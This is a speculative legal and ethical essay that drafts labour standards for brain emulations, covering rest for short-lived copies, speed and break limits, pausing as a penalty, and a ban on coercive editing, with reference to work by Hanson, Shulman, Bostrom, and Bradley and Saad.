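An employer might offer to start two copies of the translator, one to work and the other to take the afternoon off. On average the two would have plenty of leisure, but the working copy would have none. They share only the experiences they had before they were copied. *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias to a paper on cooperation between copies, notes that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks into a single mind. Without a way to merge them, the working copy cannot gain even the memory of the other's afternoon off.

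A European case involved the reverse of this averaging trick, with one person holding several contracts. A university in Bucharest employed experts for eight hours a day under their ordinary contracts and for further hours on a publicly funded project. On some days the total exceeded 13 hours, and the funding authority refused to cover about 2,800 euros of salary. The university went to court. In *Academia de Studii Economice din Bucureşti* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that each worker is entitled to the 11 hours of rest across all contracts with the same employer, not under each contract separately. Otherwise, hours of rest under one contract could be hours of work under another. The court also repeated that the directive has no category between work and rest.

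The judgment left open what happens when the contracts are with different employers. Henderson (2021), in *UK employers cannot avoid rest break requirements by splitting work between contracts*, points out that the court was partly concerned that employers might press staff to split their work between contracts, a risk that does not arise when workers choose several employers themselves. The European Commission's *Detailed report on the implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) lists 13 countries that apply the limits per worker and seven that apply them per contract. The remaining seven apply them per worker when the contracts are with one employer and per contract when the employers differ. The Commission thinks the limits should apply per worker as far as possible.

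An emulation standard would need the strictest version. The law should add up all the hours a copy works, whoever she works for, because an employer could set up a dozen companies and pass a running copy from one to the next in less than a clock second. This prevents an employer from hiding a long working day behind several contracts, but it doesn't restrict an employer whose copies all work short days.

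### Copies that never live long enough to rest

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes such an arrangement. Carl Shulman was interested in which groups of emulations would win an economic competition, and his paper contains no proposals for working hours. He begins with the large difference between a worker's best and average performance. People tire, get distracted, become bored with repetitive tasks and do no work while asleep. The scheme avoids all of this:

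1. The employer saves the worker's state regularly and finds the moment at which she was most productive.
2. When a short task comes in, the employer starts a copy from that state.
3. The copy does the task, and the employer deletes her immediately.
4. The hardware is then free for a fresh copy, who begins the next task at the same peak.

Some jobs take longer than the peak lasts, for example because the worker first has to read a long file. The employer can save a new state after she has read it and start copies from there, each doing a short part of the job. Shulman estimates that the procedure might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, and Hanson's estimate for short-lived copies is of the same order. The procedure requires deleting enormous numbers of emulations. Shulman thinks workers who care mainly about themselves would try to escape, so the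 method favours what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

These copies end before most of the directive's limits apply. A copy who exists for one hour cannot claim the break that comes with a working day of more than six hours. A copy who exists for eight hours ends before her daily rest would begin, and neither lives long enough to be owed weekly rest. A human temp who takes an eight-hour job is in the same legal position, but he goes home afterwards. The directive protects his evening by limiting what the employer may ask of him, and it doesn't need to require that he still be alive then.

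An employer could save an emulated translator on a Monday morning after a good weekend, make 1,000 copies, have each work for eight hours and then delete them all. At 1,000 times human speed, this would take 28.8 clock seconds and yield 8,000 hours of work with no leisure. One long-lived translator on a 48-hour week would take 167 weeks to do the same work and would have nearly 10,700 waking hours off. The weekend that every copy remembers took place only once, so if the employer counted it as leisure for the copies, its 35 hours would come to about two minutes each. It also came before the work, whereas European law requires daily rest to come directly after work.

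A better defence for the employer is that no copy was ever tired. The directive defines adequate rest as enough to keep workers from injuring themselves or others, or damaging their health, through fatigue or irregular working patterns. If a copy always starts fresh and stops after eight hours, the employer can argue that she needs no rest in this sense. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly fatigue builds up, a question that also arises in setting limits on continuous running. If the argument is right, the deletion is the only ground for objection under a standard that aims only to prevent suffering.

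Hanson and Shulman both give reasons why the deletion might trouble the copies less than it troubles us. In 1994 Hanson compared it to being too drunk at a party to remember it afterwards, since the person loses only what has happened since the last copy was made. He expected selection to favour workers who see it that way. Shulman adds that this view has some philosophical support. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He concedes that the survey concerned later versions of a person, not two copies who exist side by side. The translator's copies would exist side by side, and some would end while others from the same morning carried on.

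Even if Hanson is right about deletion, emulated workers may still be owed rest. His example works partly because a party is leisure. Suppose instead that a human translator works for eight hours, loses her memory of the day, wakes up believing it is still Monday morning, and does this 1,000 times. Nobody has died, but she has spent 8,000 hours at her desk without an evening off. If 1,000 copies of an emulated worker are all one person, as the comparison with forgetting implies, that person has had a terrible few years of work. If they are 1,000 people, each has had a working day with nothing after it. An employer who treats the copies as one person to excuse the deletions cannot also treat them as 1,000 people to excuse the hours.

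In his post on Shulman's paper, Hanson also argues that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. For example, the translator could agree on Sunday night that each of her copies would work for eight hours and then end. But her agreement would be only weak evidence of what the copies want.

### Three ways to assign the rest

The law could give time off to each copy or to the lineage as a whole, or it could guarantee every copy a minimum period of life after her last task. The numbers below are invented to compare these options.

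If each copy has her own right, time off should build up from the first minute of work, because an employer could avoid any threshold by stopping just short of it. With half an hour off for each hour worked, the 1,000 translators would earn four hours each for eight hours of work, or 4,000 hours in all. Splitting the work into shorter lives would not reduce that total, since 8,000 copies who worked for one hour each would also earn 4,000 hours. A ratio taken from the 48-hour week would give 80 minutes off per hour worked, which is much more generous.

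The employer could still get around the rule by saving a copy who was owed four hours, promising to restart her later and never doing so. The deadline for restarting her therefore has to be an exception and run on clock time, because no subjective time passes for a stored copy. The employer could also exploit Shulman's method for long jobs, in which a copy works for an hour and is saved, a second copy continues from that state for an hour, and so on. The eighth copy remembers eight unbroken hours of work, although no copy ran for more than one. The remedy is to make the time owed part of the saved state, so that each new copy inherits it. The eight copies would then be owed 18 hours between them, while a single copy who did the same work would be owed four, which would give the employer a reason to keep one worker running rather than replace her every hour.

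The rule needs another provision for very short lives. A copy who works for five minutes earns two and a half minutes off, in which she can do almost nothing. If the law required time off in blocks of at least an hour, such copies would become expensive, and employers would probably give a dozen five-minute tasks to one copy instead.

A duty on the lineage would fit more easily with how Hanson thinks emulations would organise themselves. He expects lineages to act as units of finance, liability and labour negotiation, and in 1994 he suggested that lenders might lend to a whole family of copies. He also expects emulations to want reliable records of who was copied from whom, which an inspector would need. In the example, the lineage would have to provide 4,000 hours of leisure, which any of its members could take. This would preserve some leisure even if employers kept using short-lived copies,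 so it has some value to a legislature that mainly wants music and friendship to survive.

A leisure quota set for a whole lineage would do little for the copies who work. One favoured copy could take all 4,000 hours, a holiday of 250 days at 16 waking hours a day, while the others had nothing. An old lineage might not need any new leisure, because the idle hours of its retired members would already count towards the quota. The employer could even start 500 copies from one saved state and give them the same eight hours in the same virtual garden, doing much the same things. If a lineage worked for hundreds of employers, each could claim that another was providing the leisure. A drafter could exclude retired copies and make each employer responsible for leisure in proportion to the hours it used, but a worker who was never off duty would still have no claim of her own.

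The most direct response to Shulman's scheme is to guarantee each copy a minimum life after work. If every copy were entitled to 16 waking hours after her last task, the 1,000 translators would have 16,000 hours between them, and a copy made for a five-minute job would get as much time as one who had worked all day. Employers would have a strong reason to create fewer copies and keep them longer. Because the 16 hours do not grow with the length of the work, employers would also have a reason to work each copy as long as possible first, so the rule needs to be combined with ordinary limits on hours.

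Employers would try to avoid reaching the last task. They could keep a copy in storage between jobs and never declare her finished. They could also grant the 16 hours at one thousandth of human speed, which would stretch them over nearly two clock years, and hope to be out of business before the end. Hanson notes that slow retirement is very cheap, but that a slow retiree's life expectancy depends on the stability of the society around her. A copy running that slowly would also be unable to talk to anyone she had worked with. A deadline set in clock time would prevent both delays.

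The best draft probably combines the right of each copy with some protection after the last task, and leaves the lineage out unless the legislature wants to support leisure for its own sake. It might read as follows, alongside the converted daily and weekly limits for workers who live long enough to reach them:

1. Each copy earns half an hour of off-duty time for every subjective hour she works, counted from her first minute and for all employers together.
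2. A copy started from a saved state inherits in full any off-duty time owed to the worker in that state.
3. The employer provides the time after the work that earned it, in blocks of at least one subjective hour, and within one clock hour of the end of the task.
4. The employer may not delete or store a copy who is still owed time.
5. After that time the copy may continue to run at a modest speed, and only she, when asked after her last task, may decide otherwise.

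Without the fifth clause, the employer could delete a copy at the end of her evening off, and she would never remember the evening. The definition of off-duty time would then fail in the cases it was written for. The clause also prevents the original from consenting for the copy. The individual opt-out from the 48-hour week in European law is a precedent. According to the Commission's guidance, a union cannot give this consent on a worker's behalf, and a worker who refuses consent or later withdraws it must not suffer any detriment.

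Even so, asking every copy is a weaker safeguard than asking 1,000 human workers, because copies who differ by only eight hours of experience will mostly give the same answer. If an employer picked an original who shared Hanson's view of deletion, it could expect nearly all her copies to decline to go on living, sincerely and after a proper interview. An inspector who counted 1,000 consents would have learned little more than what the original thought when she was copied.

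## Writing limits on speed and continuous running

The off-duty rule counts subjective hours, so a worker running at 1,000 times human speed gets the same subjective time off as one running at human speed. A drafter might still want to limit the speed itself, or how long an employer may keep a worker running without a break. The case for limiting speed is harder to make, because it is not obvious that running fast affects the worker.

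### Whether speed is a harm in itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky propose a principle of subjective rate of time, though they don't argue for it. It holds that when the length of an experience matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Subjective duration here depends on how fast the brain's processes run, not on how long the experience seems to last. A stimulant may make an hour seem longer because thoughts race, but the brain's basic computations probably run at much the same speed. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed has all its brain processes sped up together, and could finish reading the morning newspaper while a dropped coffee mug was still falling.

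If the principle is right, speed alone harms nobody. Suppose an employer runs the emulated translator through the same week twice, from the same saved state and in identical virtual surroundings, first at human speed and then at speed 1,000. The fast week takes about ten minutes of clock time, but her experiences are the same in both weeks and she cannot tell which one she is in. A speed cap below 1,000 would forbid the fast week, although it is no better or worse for her than the slow one.

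In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen denies that such examples support the principle. In his version, engineers record all the neural activity in a woman's life and replay it on computers of different speeds, so that one replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Many people feel that every replay goes equally well for her, since she could not tell them apart. Mogensen argues that to compare experiences that stretch over time, we have to match the moments of one replay with those of another. If we match them by the clock, the replays differ at almost every point. If we match them by subjective time, we have assumed what the example was meant to show. If any matching is allowed, a steady pain that lasts one second is as bad as the same pain lasting two, which cannot be right.

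He also considers what could make time feel slow. Thoughts might run fast compared with outside events, or perception might take in more moments per second. He thinks neither is, in itself, a reason to count a pain as worse.

If clock time is what counts, a miserable year at speed 1,000 is only about as bad as nine miserable hours at human speed. Running workers fast would then reduce the suffering of unhappy workers and the happiness of happy ones. Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, and at speed 1,000 a working life of 300 years takes less than four clock months. A speed cap would benefit a contented worker by making that life last longer in clock time. But the same reasoning makes an hour's pleasure at one thousandth of human speed worth 42 days of pleasure at human speed, which few legislators would accept. Mogensen's argument removes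 one argument for the principle without showing that clock time is the right measure. A labour standard can count subjective hours while the question stays open, since tiredness, boredom and progress on a sonata all follow the worker's own time.

### What goes wrong around a fast worker

The more likely harms come from the difference between the worker's speed and everyone else's. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) argues that human rights usually depend on dealings with other people and institutions, so emulated people need access to real-time interaction. A worker running at 1,000 times human speed could wait 82 subjective years for a reply from a labour inspectorate that answers complaints within 30 clock days.

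Pauses that a manager would not notice are very long for a fast worker. At speed 1,000, one clock hour is about 42 subjective days. If the human staff go home at five and return at nine, the worker waits 22 months for the answer to a question she asked at closing time. How much this hurts her depends on what company she has. In 1994 Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, though even crude eyes and fingers might be enough to make life worth living. A team copied together and running at one speed could perhaps live through the 22 months as a ship's crew lives through a long voyage. A single copy in an empty virtual office would spend them in solitary confinement, even if her manager meant no harm.

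Pay by output adds pressure to run faster or work longer when customers pay for early delivery. Hanson notes in a footnote that the low wages he predicts are per product, not per hour. A translator paid by the page gains little from running faster if doubling her speed doubles her hardware costs, because each page still costs her the same. But a rival running at twice her speed takes the urgent jobs, so she must either match his speed, which separates her from her slower friends, or work through her evenings.

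A speed cap could make this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a publisher wants a novel translated in one clock hour, and that the work takes 1,000 subjective hours and must be done by a single mind to keep the style consistent. At speed 1,500, the translator can meet the deadline only by working 16 hours a day for two months, with time only for sleep. At speed 3,500, she can do it on a 48-hour week. The faster schedule uses 2.3 times as much computing, so the employer has a reason to avoid it, but a cap of 1,500 would prevent even a humane employer from choosing it. A cap that applied to off-duty hours would also rule out the fast leisure that Hanson expects, which gives people time off with little delay to their work.

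A low speed cap would also hurt workers. Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles in size every few weeks, and he expects emulations slower than about 1,000 times human speed to see their jobs change before their careers end. A worker legally limited to 10 times human speed would have to retrain repeatedly.

### Whom a cap would protect

A speed cap would not do much to protect human jobs, though humans might want one for that reason. Hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, so an employer limited to human speed could replace one emulated translator at speed 1,000 with 1,000 copies at human speed, who would together do as many hours of work in each clock hour. The copies would cost somewhat more because they need more memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation at twice the speed needs about twice the computing power but about the same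 memory, so 1,000 slow copies need 1,000 times the memory of one fast one. If memory is a small part of the cost, human translators would face nearly the same competition with the cap as without it.

A speed cap would protect people more where one mind has to handle a whole task. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the examples of designing a large piece of software and managing a large firm, which he thinks a single very fast boss might run. He also expects faster minds to win arguments, because they have longer to think between replies. An employer's negotiator at speed 10,000 has ten hours to consider each offer for every hour that a worker at speed 1,000 has. If this is the concern, a narrower rule could require both sides in a negotiation over pay or conditions to have equal subjective time. This would also protect human workers, and it would not limit anyone's speed outside the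 negotiation.

Hanson opposes rights of this kind in general. In *Random Rights Are Bad*, he replied to the writer George Dvorsky, who had endorsed Sandberg's suggestion of "time-rate rights", including a right to live in real time. Hanson compared it to a law that every restaurant meal must come with free drinks, a waiter and a window seat, which would put food trucks out of business. If a copy would have lived at one thousandth of human speed, guaranteeing her human speed multiplies the cost of her life by about a thousand, and she might never be created. One commenter answered that a right which emulations can waive takes no options from them and only stops people who create them in order to abuse them. That works if emulations can freely choose whether to waive the right, but a copy who needs the job might be unable to refuse.

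Hanson's calculation is an argument against a minimum speed. A maximum speed would not price anyone out of existence in the same way, because it leaves the cost of a subjective hour roughly unchanged. But Hanson also asks anyone who limits people's options to show why that limit helps them, and this is hard to show for a general speed cap. A cap forbids some harmless lives, and it can leave workers less time to rest when a deadline is set in clock time. If the purpose is to compensate humans for lower wages, Hanson's 1994 suggestion to tax uploads and their copies and give the money to the people who lose out is more direct.

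### Long hours and tired workers

The best-known evidence on long hours for human workers comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where people worked 60 to 100 hours a week, according to Government Executive's *You Really Can Work Longer Hours Without Killing Your Productivity* (2014). A government committee on the health of munition workers recorded hours and output, mostly in 1916. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), by the Stanford economist John Pencavel, analyzes these records, most of which concern women, and finds that output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold, above which each further hour added less.

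soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a review of the research, describes two studies of how output changes with hours worked. In Pencavel's 122 weekly observations, 1 per cent more hours went with 1.002 per cent more output in weeks of under 49 hours, but only 0.172 per cent more in longer weeks. The standard error of the second figure is 0.089, so the true effect could be close to nothing. If 0.172 holds throughout the upper range, going from 49 hours to 70 adds 43 per cent to the hours and about 6 per cent to the output. Collewet and Sauermann (2017) found no threshold in 33,123 agent-days at a call centre, where 1 per cent more hours in a day went with about 0.9 per cent more calls. Neither study assigned hours at random, and their results are hard to compare because Pencavel measured the length of the week and Collewet and Sauermann the length of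 the day.

Measuring output also misses some effects of fatigue. Shulman cites a 2006 study of extended hospital shifts by Laura Barger and colleagues, which covered medical errors, harm to patients and lapses of attention. Unlike a tired translator, who wastes her employer's money, a tired doctor can injure somebody else. Where mistakes harm third parties, a limit on continuous running can be justified without evidence that long hours are bad for the worker.

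Pencavel later proposed an explanation for the munitions figures in *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours* (2016): a long week causes more fatigue and stress and leaves too little time to recover before the next. This gives employers of humans a selfish reason to grant weekends, and the same reason should apply to an emulated worker who lives continuously, because her brain model tires as the original brain did.

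Pencavel's findings need not apply to a worker whom the employer resets. Suppose the employer runs the translator for a 49-hour week, stops her on Saturday morning, and restores her to her Monday state. She starts the next week just as fresh, and the employer saves the computing that her weekend would have used. By Pencavel's figures, every hour she works falls in the productive range. The same evidence that led some employers of humans to shorten the week would give this employer a reason to abolish the weekend. But a worker who is reset each week cannot learn from it. Pencavel's findings therefore apply best to long-lived workers in jobs where experience counts, and worst to short-lived copies, who by Hanson's estimate would do most of the work.

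Continuous running would still need regulating even if employers reset workers after every shift. If an employer runs a copy for 30 hours without sleep, the copy is exhausted for the last ten, and deleting the memory afterwards does not change how those hours felt. The case for a limit should rest on how each stretch feels to the worker, so an employer cannot rebut it by showing that output held up.

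### Three wordings

A drafter could limit speed, the subjective time between outside contacts, or the subjective time between breaks. The figures in the table are illustrations.

| Wording | At speed 1,000 | What an employer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No worker may run faster than 1,000 times human speed | Allowed | Keep her alone for months, or work her for 30 hours without sleep |
| No worker may go more than seven subjective days without a two-way conversation with somebody the employer does not control | A conversation at least every ten clock minutes | Work her without sleep between conversations |
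| No worker may work more than six subjective hours without a break, or stay awake more than 16 without the chance to sleep | A break every 22 clock seconds and sleep every 58 | Keep her isolated for as long as it likes |

The rule on contact caps a worker's speed according to how often somebody outside is available. If the law allows a gap of G subjective hours between contacts, and somebody is available every D clock hours, her speed can be at most G/D times real time. With a gap of one week, or 168 hours, an adviser available once an hour allows a speed of 168, and one available every ten minutes allows about 1,000. An employer who wants more speed has to arrange more frequent contact, for example with an emulated union official who runs as fast as the worker. The employer could also pause her until a human is free, and she would notice no wait.

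"Contact" needs a definition that excludes recorded greetings. The other person should be able to answer, and the worker should be able to raise any subject she likes. If the adviser is human, she would have to slow down to human speed for the conversation. An hour of this uses very little computing, but it delays her project by an hour of clock time, in which she could otherwise have lived through 42 days. Employers would probably prefer emulated advisers, and the law would then have to say who may employ them.

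The rule on breaks is the simplest to borrow from human law and the only one of the three that deals with fatigue. Each new copy has to inherit the hours already worked in her saved state, as with time off owed. The rule alone cannot stop an employer from resetting a worker every five hours. To prevent that, the law must also let each copy earn off-duty time from her first minute of work.

The contact and break rules together address isolation and exhaustion, which a speed cap affects only incidentally, and both still let an employer run off-duty hours fast. I would reserve speed limits for negotiations and similar dealings in which one side is harmed because the other has more time to think.

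### Pausing and slowing as penalties

Employers could also misuse speed by slowing or pausing a worker. A manager who dislikes an argument could pause the translator for a clock minute or run her slowly for a day. Pausing her would save most of the hardware cost and leave only the cost of storing her state, whereas suspending a human worker on full pay costs the employer a wage. Dvorsky's proposed rights include a right not to be shut down against one's will, and a pause is a shutdown even if the employer promises to restart the worker.

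Subjective time works as a measure for rules on work and rest, but not for rules on pausing and slowing. A paused worker experiences nothing, so a rule that measured only her subjective time would count a pause of any length as zero. But if she and her friends normally run at speed 1,000, she misses nearly 17 hours of their lives in a pause of one clock minute, and 82 years in a pause of 30 days. Slowing her has the same effect more gradually and, as Hanson says of slow retirees, leaves her more exposed to upheavals in the outside world.

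A better measure of the loss is the subjective time the worker would otherwise have had. If her usual speed is S and the employer runs her at speed s for a clock time t, she loses (S − s) × t. At a usual speed of 1,000, she loses 1,000 subjective minutes in a one-minute pause and 900 in a minute at speed 100. The law could forbid employers to impose any such loss as discipline, and limit the loss from maintenance and moves between machines to perhaps one subjective hour a day. Longer pauses would need her agreement and a restart date fixed in clock time. Someone other than the employer should have the right to demand the restart, because she cannot complain while paused.

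Running a worker fast can also be a punishment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a four-year prison sentence for an upload should mean four years of clock time, which could be thousands of years for the prisoner, or four subjective years, which might pass in a couple of days. An employer who shuts the translator in an empty room for an hour of clock time at speed 1,000 imposes 42 days of solitary confinement. The law should measure confinement by her subjective time, and pausing and slowing by the outside time she misses, so that an employer cannot choose whichever measure makes the penalty look shorter.

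## Writing the ban on coercive editing

Limits on hours, isolation and pauses work best when a worker wants them and complains if her employer breaks them. An employer who can edit her could make her stop wanting the limits and stop complaining, so every other rule in the standard depends on a ban on coercive editing. The ban is also the hardest rule to word, because almost everything an employer does changes a worker's mind a little.

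### How an employer could change a worker's mind

The most direct way to edit a worker is to alter the brain model itself. Shulman imagines engineers changing the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or different genes. He expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. An employer could find those few by trying many changes, deleting the failures and reusing their hardware. Shulman thinks the search would not be feasible without the deletions. Hanson's idea of rerunning each trial from the same starting point would make the search precise, because the employer could compare a changed copy with an unchanged one that was identical until the change.

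Training could achieve much the same without directly editing the model. In Shulman's scheme, an employer teaches thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, tests them all, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. An employer could select translators for obedience as well as skill, and Shulman says that the same methods could yield emulations with "trusted motivations". The employer could check their loyalty with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that experiments on exact copies could find a mind's weak points, and that an attack perfected on a few copies would then work on the whole lineage. A manager who wanted the translators to give up their evenings could try 100 speeches on 100 copies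 and give the most effective one to the rest.

A reset changes a mind by removing something from it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional case in which resetting a worker is the cheapest way to run her. In 2080 a company called OpenMind creates an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is not a copy of any one person, but OpenMind could treat the translator the same way. Emma does nothing useful while she sleeps, and her performance drops sharply after about 100 subjective years. To avoid spending computing on sleep and decline, OpenMind keeps returning her to earlier, more productive states. It finds that for many bureaucratic tasks she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

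OpenMind also resets Emma for safety. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. An automated process links stress or fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. The economic motive for resetting her is realistic, because the same savings make short-lived copies cheap, though Bradley and Saad do not present Emma as a forecast of how companies will typically treat emulations.

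An employer could also edit no one and keep only the copies who comply, much as Hanson expected lenders to favour workers with few demands.

### Defining coercive editing

A ban on changing a worker's mind without her consent covers too much if taken literally, because a pep talk, a training course and an ordinary day at work all alter the connections in a brain model. Bradley and Saad object to OpenMind's interventions partly because they bypass the ordinary process by which Emma forms beliefs. A drafter could build on this by defining an edit as any change to a worker's state that does not come from running her normally. Parameter changes, resets and the equivalents of drugs would then be edits, but a pep talk would not.

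The speech that the manager perfected on 100 copies would not be an edit either, though it might change the translator as much as a drug would. The law could require the employer to tell her that it tested the speech on her copies and how many of them gave in, so that she could defend herself better. Faked experiences need a separate rule. OpenMind puts Emma through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and she perceives these through her senses as she would real events. The law could forbid employers to deceive workers about their real circumstances in order to change their attitudes.

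The law should also treat a change to a saved state as a change to the worker stored in it. Otherwise, an employer could edit a saved state instead of a running worker, then start a copy from it. The copy would wake with the new wishes and never have had any others, so the employer might argue that nobody's mind had changed. It might also quote Bostrom and Shulman, who hold that designing AIs to have specific motivations "is not generally wrong". But an emulation's saved state already holds a person with wishes of her own, whereas the designer of a new AI may be starting from nothing.

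If the ban defined coercive editing as editing meant to make a worker work harder or object less, the employer would have another defence. It could say that it only wanted to relieve the translator's anxiety, and that her longer hours were a side effect. An inspector would find this hard to disprove, because an edit that made her calmer would probably also make her work longer. A simpler rule would require consent for every edit and let the purpose affect only the penalty.

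A ban on coercive editing still has to deal with workers who want to be edited. Suppose a translator finds proofreading tedious and asks for an edit that makes it less boring. Bostrom and Shulman list benefits of being able to change one's own mind, such as breaking unwanted habits, keeping promises and coping better with adversity. A ban on all editing would deny her these. However, she may be asking only because all the proofreading now goes to a colleague who has had the edit. Boredom can also be a sign that a job is not worth doing, so the edit might keep her in work she would otherwise have left.

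The law could allow this edit for a fixed period, such as one subjective week. The employer would then have to restore the original setting without changing her memories, so that she could be bored again when she decided whether to renew the edit. This assumes that engineers can undo one change without disturbing anything else, which they may be unable to do if they copied the brain without understanding it. An edit that nobody can undo should need stricter approval.

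A worker whose employer tells her to accept an edit or be shut down has not consented, even if she says yes. The ban should also cover milder threats, because an emulated worker who loses her job may also lose her hardware. Consent should count only if she could refuse without losing her job, her usual speed or her running time. If a job needs an edited mind, for example one that can operate a machine with eight arms, the employer could still offer it to volunteers, as long as those who declined kept the jobs they had.

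### Whose consent counts

A worker who consents before an edit still has her original values, but she has to guess what the edit will be like. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a person may not foresee the drawbacks of a change in her motives, and that the new motives may then make her unwilling to reverse it. For example, the translator might agree to care a little more about deadlines, and afterwards care enough about them to think that reconsidering the edit would waste time.

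An employer who can reset an emulated worker can easily obtain her consent dishonestly. If she refuses on Tuesday, the employer can reset her to Monday and ask again with different wording. Suppose she has a 5 per cent chance of saying yes each time, depending on her mood and how the manager puts it. After 14 attempts the employer is more likely than not to have a yes, and after 45 the chance is about 90 per cent. She remembers only the last request. A refusal should therefore still count after the employer resets her to an earlier state, and the employer should have to tell every copy how many others it has asked and what they answered.

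A worker who has lived with an edit knows what it is like, but her approval may be a product of the edit. Emma would happily say that she enjoyed filing taxes, since OpenMind has every reason to make her enjoy it. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma cannot consent in advance to the process that will give her the disposition to consent. They add that her consent is not informed while the company deceives her, and that she changes so much during training that agreement at one stage does not show agreement at the next. A worker's objection to an edit is still useful evidence. If an edited translator says that she wants her old mind back, she says so despite whatever the employer did to make her content, and the law should give her a right to have the edit reversed.

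The edit can wrong the translator even if it makes her happier, which the employer might offer as a defence. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence, in which OpenMind gives Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that a person cannot justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by having once supported her pay rise. The theft wrongs her even if the rise was worth more than $1,000.

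A harder case for a ban is a mind that never had other wishes. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument imagined by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers give it an intense desire to dive into the sun and send back data, and it knows this and joyfully approves. Some philosophers think it is permissible to create such willing servants, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be wrong if the mission were trivial, because Sun Probe would then show a lack of self-respect. Whichever view is right, the case for editing an emulated worker is weaker, because somebody with ordinary human wishes existed before the edit and the law can require that she be asked first.

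An independent guardian could judge an edit without having undergone it. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need something like the protective services that guard against child abuse, since an owner could create, imprison and manipulate them invisibly inside a computer. Such a public agency could employ guardians. A guardian appointed by the employer would be a much weaker safeguard. Bradley and Saad consider giving Emma a welfare officer at OpenMind and conclude that this may be necessary but is far from sufficient. They also note that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, not suffering itself. A guardian who relied on the company's reports would inherit this bias. Even an honest guardian cannot know how much the translator would mind losing her taste for Schubert.

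Bostrom and Shulman suggest a procedure that uses saved states to combine the worker's original values with knowledge of the results. A state saved before the edit would evaluate the change after seeing its effects, and could approve or veto it. In the translator's case, it might work as follows:

1. The employer saves her state and, with her permission, applies the edit to one copy.
2. The edited copy lives and works for a subjective month, which takes about 44 clock minutes at speed 1,000.
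3. A guardian starts another copy from the unedited state. She reads the records and talks to the edited copy for as long as she likes.
4. If she vetoes the edit, the employer may not apply it to anybody else, and the edited copy may ask for its reversal.

Having an earlier state of the worker review each edit is the most informative form of consent, but an employer could still manipulate it. It could make 50 small edits and ask the most recent state to approve each one. Every reviewer might find the next edit tolerable, even if the original worker would have been appalled by the final result. Using a reviewer from before the first edit would prevent this. After 20 subjective years, however, that reviewer would know nothing of her successor's marriage or changed opinions, so she might reject an edit that suited her successor. For a long-lived worker, the law could require both an early reviewer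 and a recent one. Each reviewer is also a person who needs time off and somewhere to run afterwards, so these reviews would be expensive, and small temporary edits might not justify them.

The evidence of consent required for an edit could depend on who benefits from it. Bradley and Saad point out that we require much stronger evidence of informed consent from somebody who donates a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment for her own benefit. An edit that relieves a worker's grief is closer to the routine treatment, but one that removes her wish for weekends is closer to the donation. The second kind could require approval from the worker, an unedited reviewer and a guardian.

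Some edits cannot wait for consent. If a fault in the hormone model leaves the translator in continuous panic, she may be unable to consider a repair. A guardian acting alone could approve it, provided that the translator could have it reversed when she recovered. Employers might also claim that an edit is needed for public safety, as OpenMind does. Bradley and Saad accept that there is strong moral reason to make powerful AI systems safe, but they think the history of atrocities justified by a greater good should make us sceptical of such claims. A safety exception would need a regulator's approval, and it would be hard to justify for an emulated translator who was no more dangerous than a human one.

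### The editing clause in a fictional licence

The fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* provides a draft to start from. Its narrator, LoadBear, died in 2028, and a society of enthusiasts emulated him in 2037. He offers his saved state to anybody who accepts his terms, because he wants as many backups of himself as possible. The terms let a user edit him only with his prior permission, or if a recognised third party confirms that the edit is necessary under legal principles that define when editing a mind without consent is the least bad option. Rolling him back to an earlier state also needs his prior consent, since he regards it as much the same as deleting the running copy.

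The requirement of prior permission and the exception for necessity are both sound. It is also right that a user cannot get LoadBear drunk, have him agree to something and hold him to it when he is sober, because only a competent mind can consent. The same principle would invalidate any consent that a worker gave under the influence of an earlier edit she had not agreed to.

The clause does little to protect LoadBear if he refuses. He tells users that his permission will be easy to get, because he wants to run at least as much as they want to run him. But he also acknowledges that whoever starts a copy can slow him down or delete him. Users therefore have the same power over him that makes the translator's consent worthless when the choice is to accept an edit or be shut down. The terms recommend storing an unwanted copy instead of deleting him, but do not require it, and a stored copy experiences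 nothing. A statute based on this clause would have to protect workers who refuse.

One of the optional edits shows why workers might agree even without a threat. The fictional LoadBear sleeps for about 40 per cent of his time and can work for at most 25 per cent, or 42 hours a week. An edit called SleepCompression cuts his sleep to 10 per cent, and with some other adjustments he can then work more than half the time. If he works exactly half, or 84 hours a week, he has about 67 waking hours free, compared with about 59 before, so both he and the user gain. This is a good argument for allowing consensual edits, but LoadBear's gain depends on how much of the week the user takes. At 60 per cent, he would have about 50 free hours, fewer than he started with. The law would therefore need to keep its limit on working hours for edited workers too.

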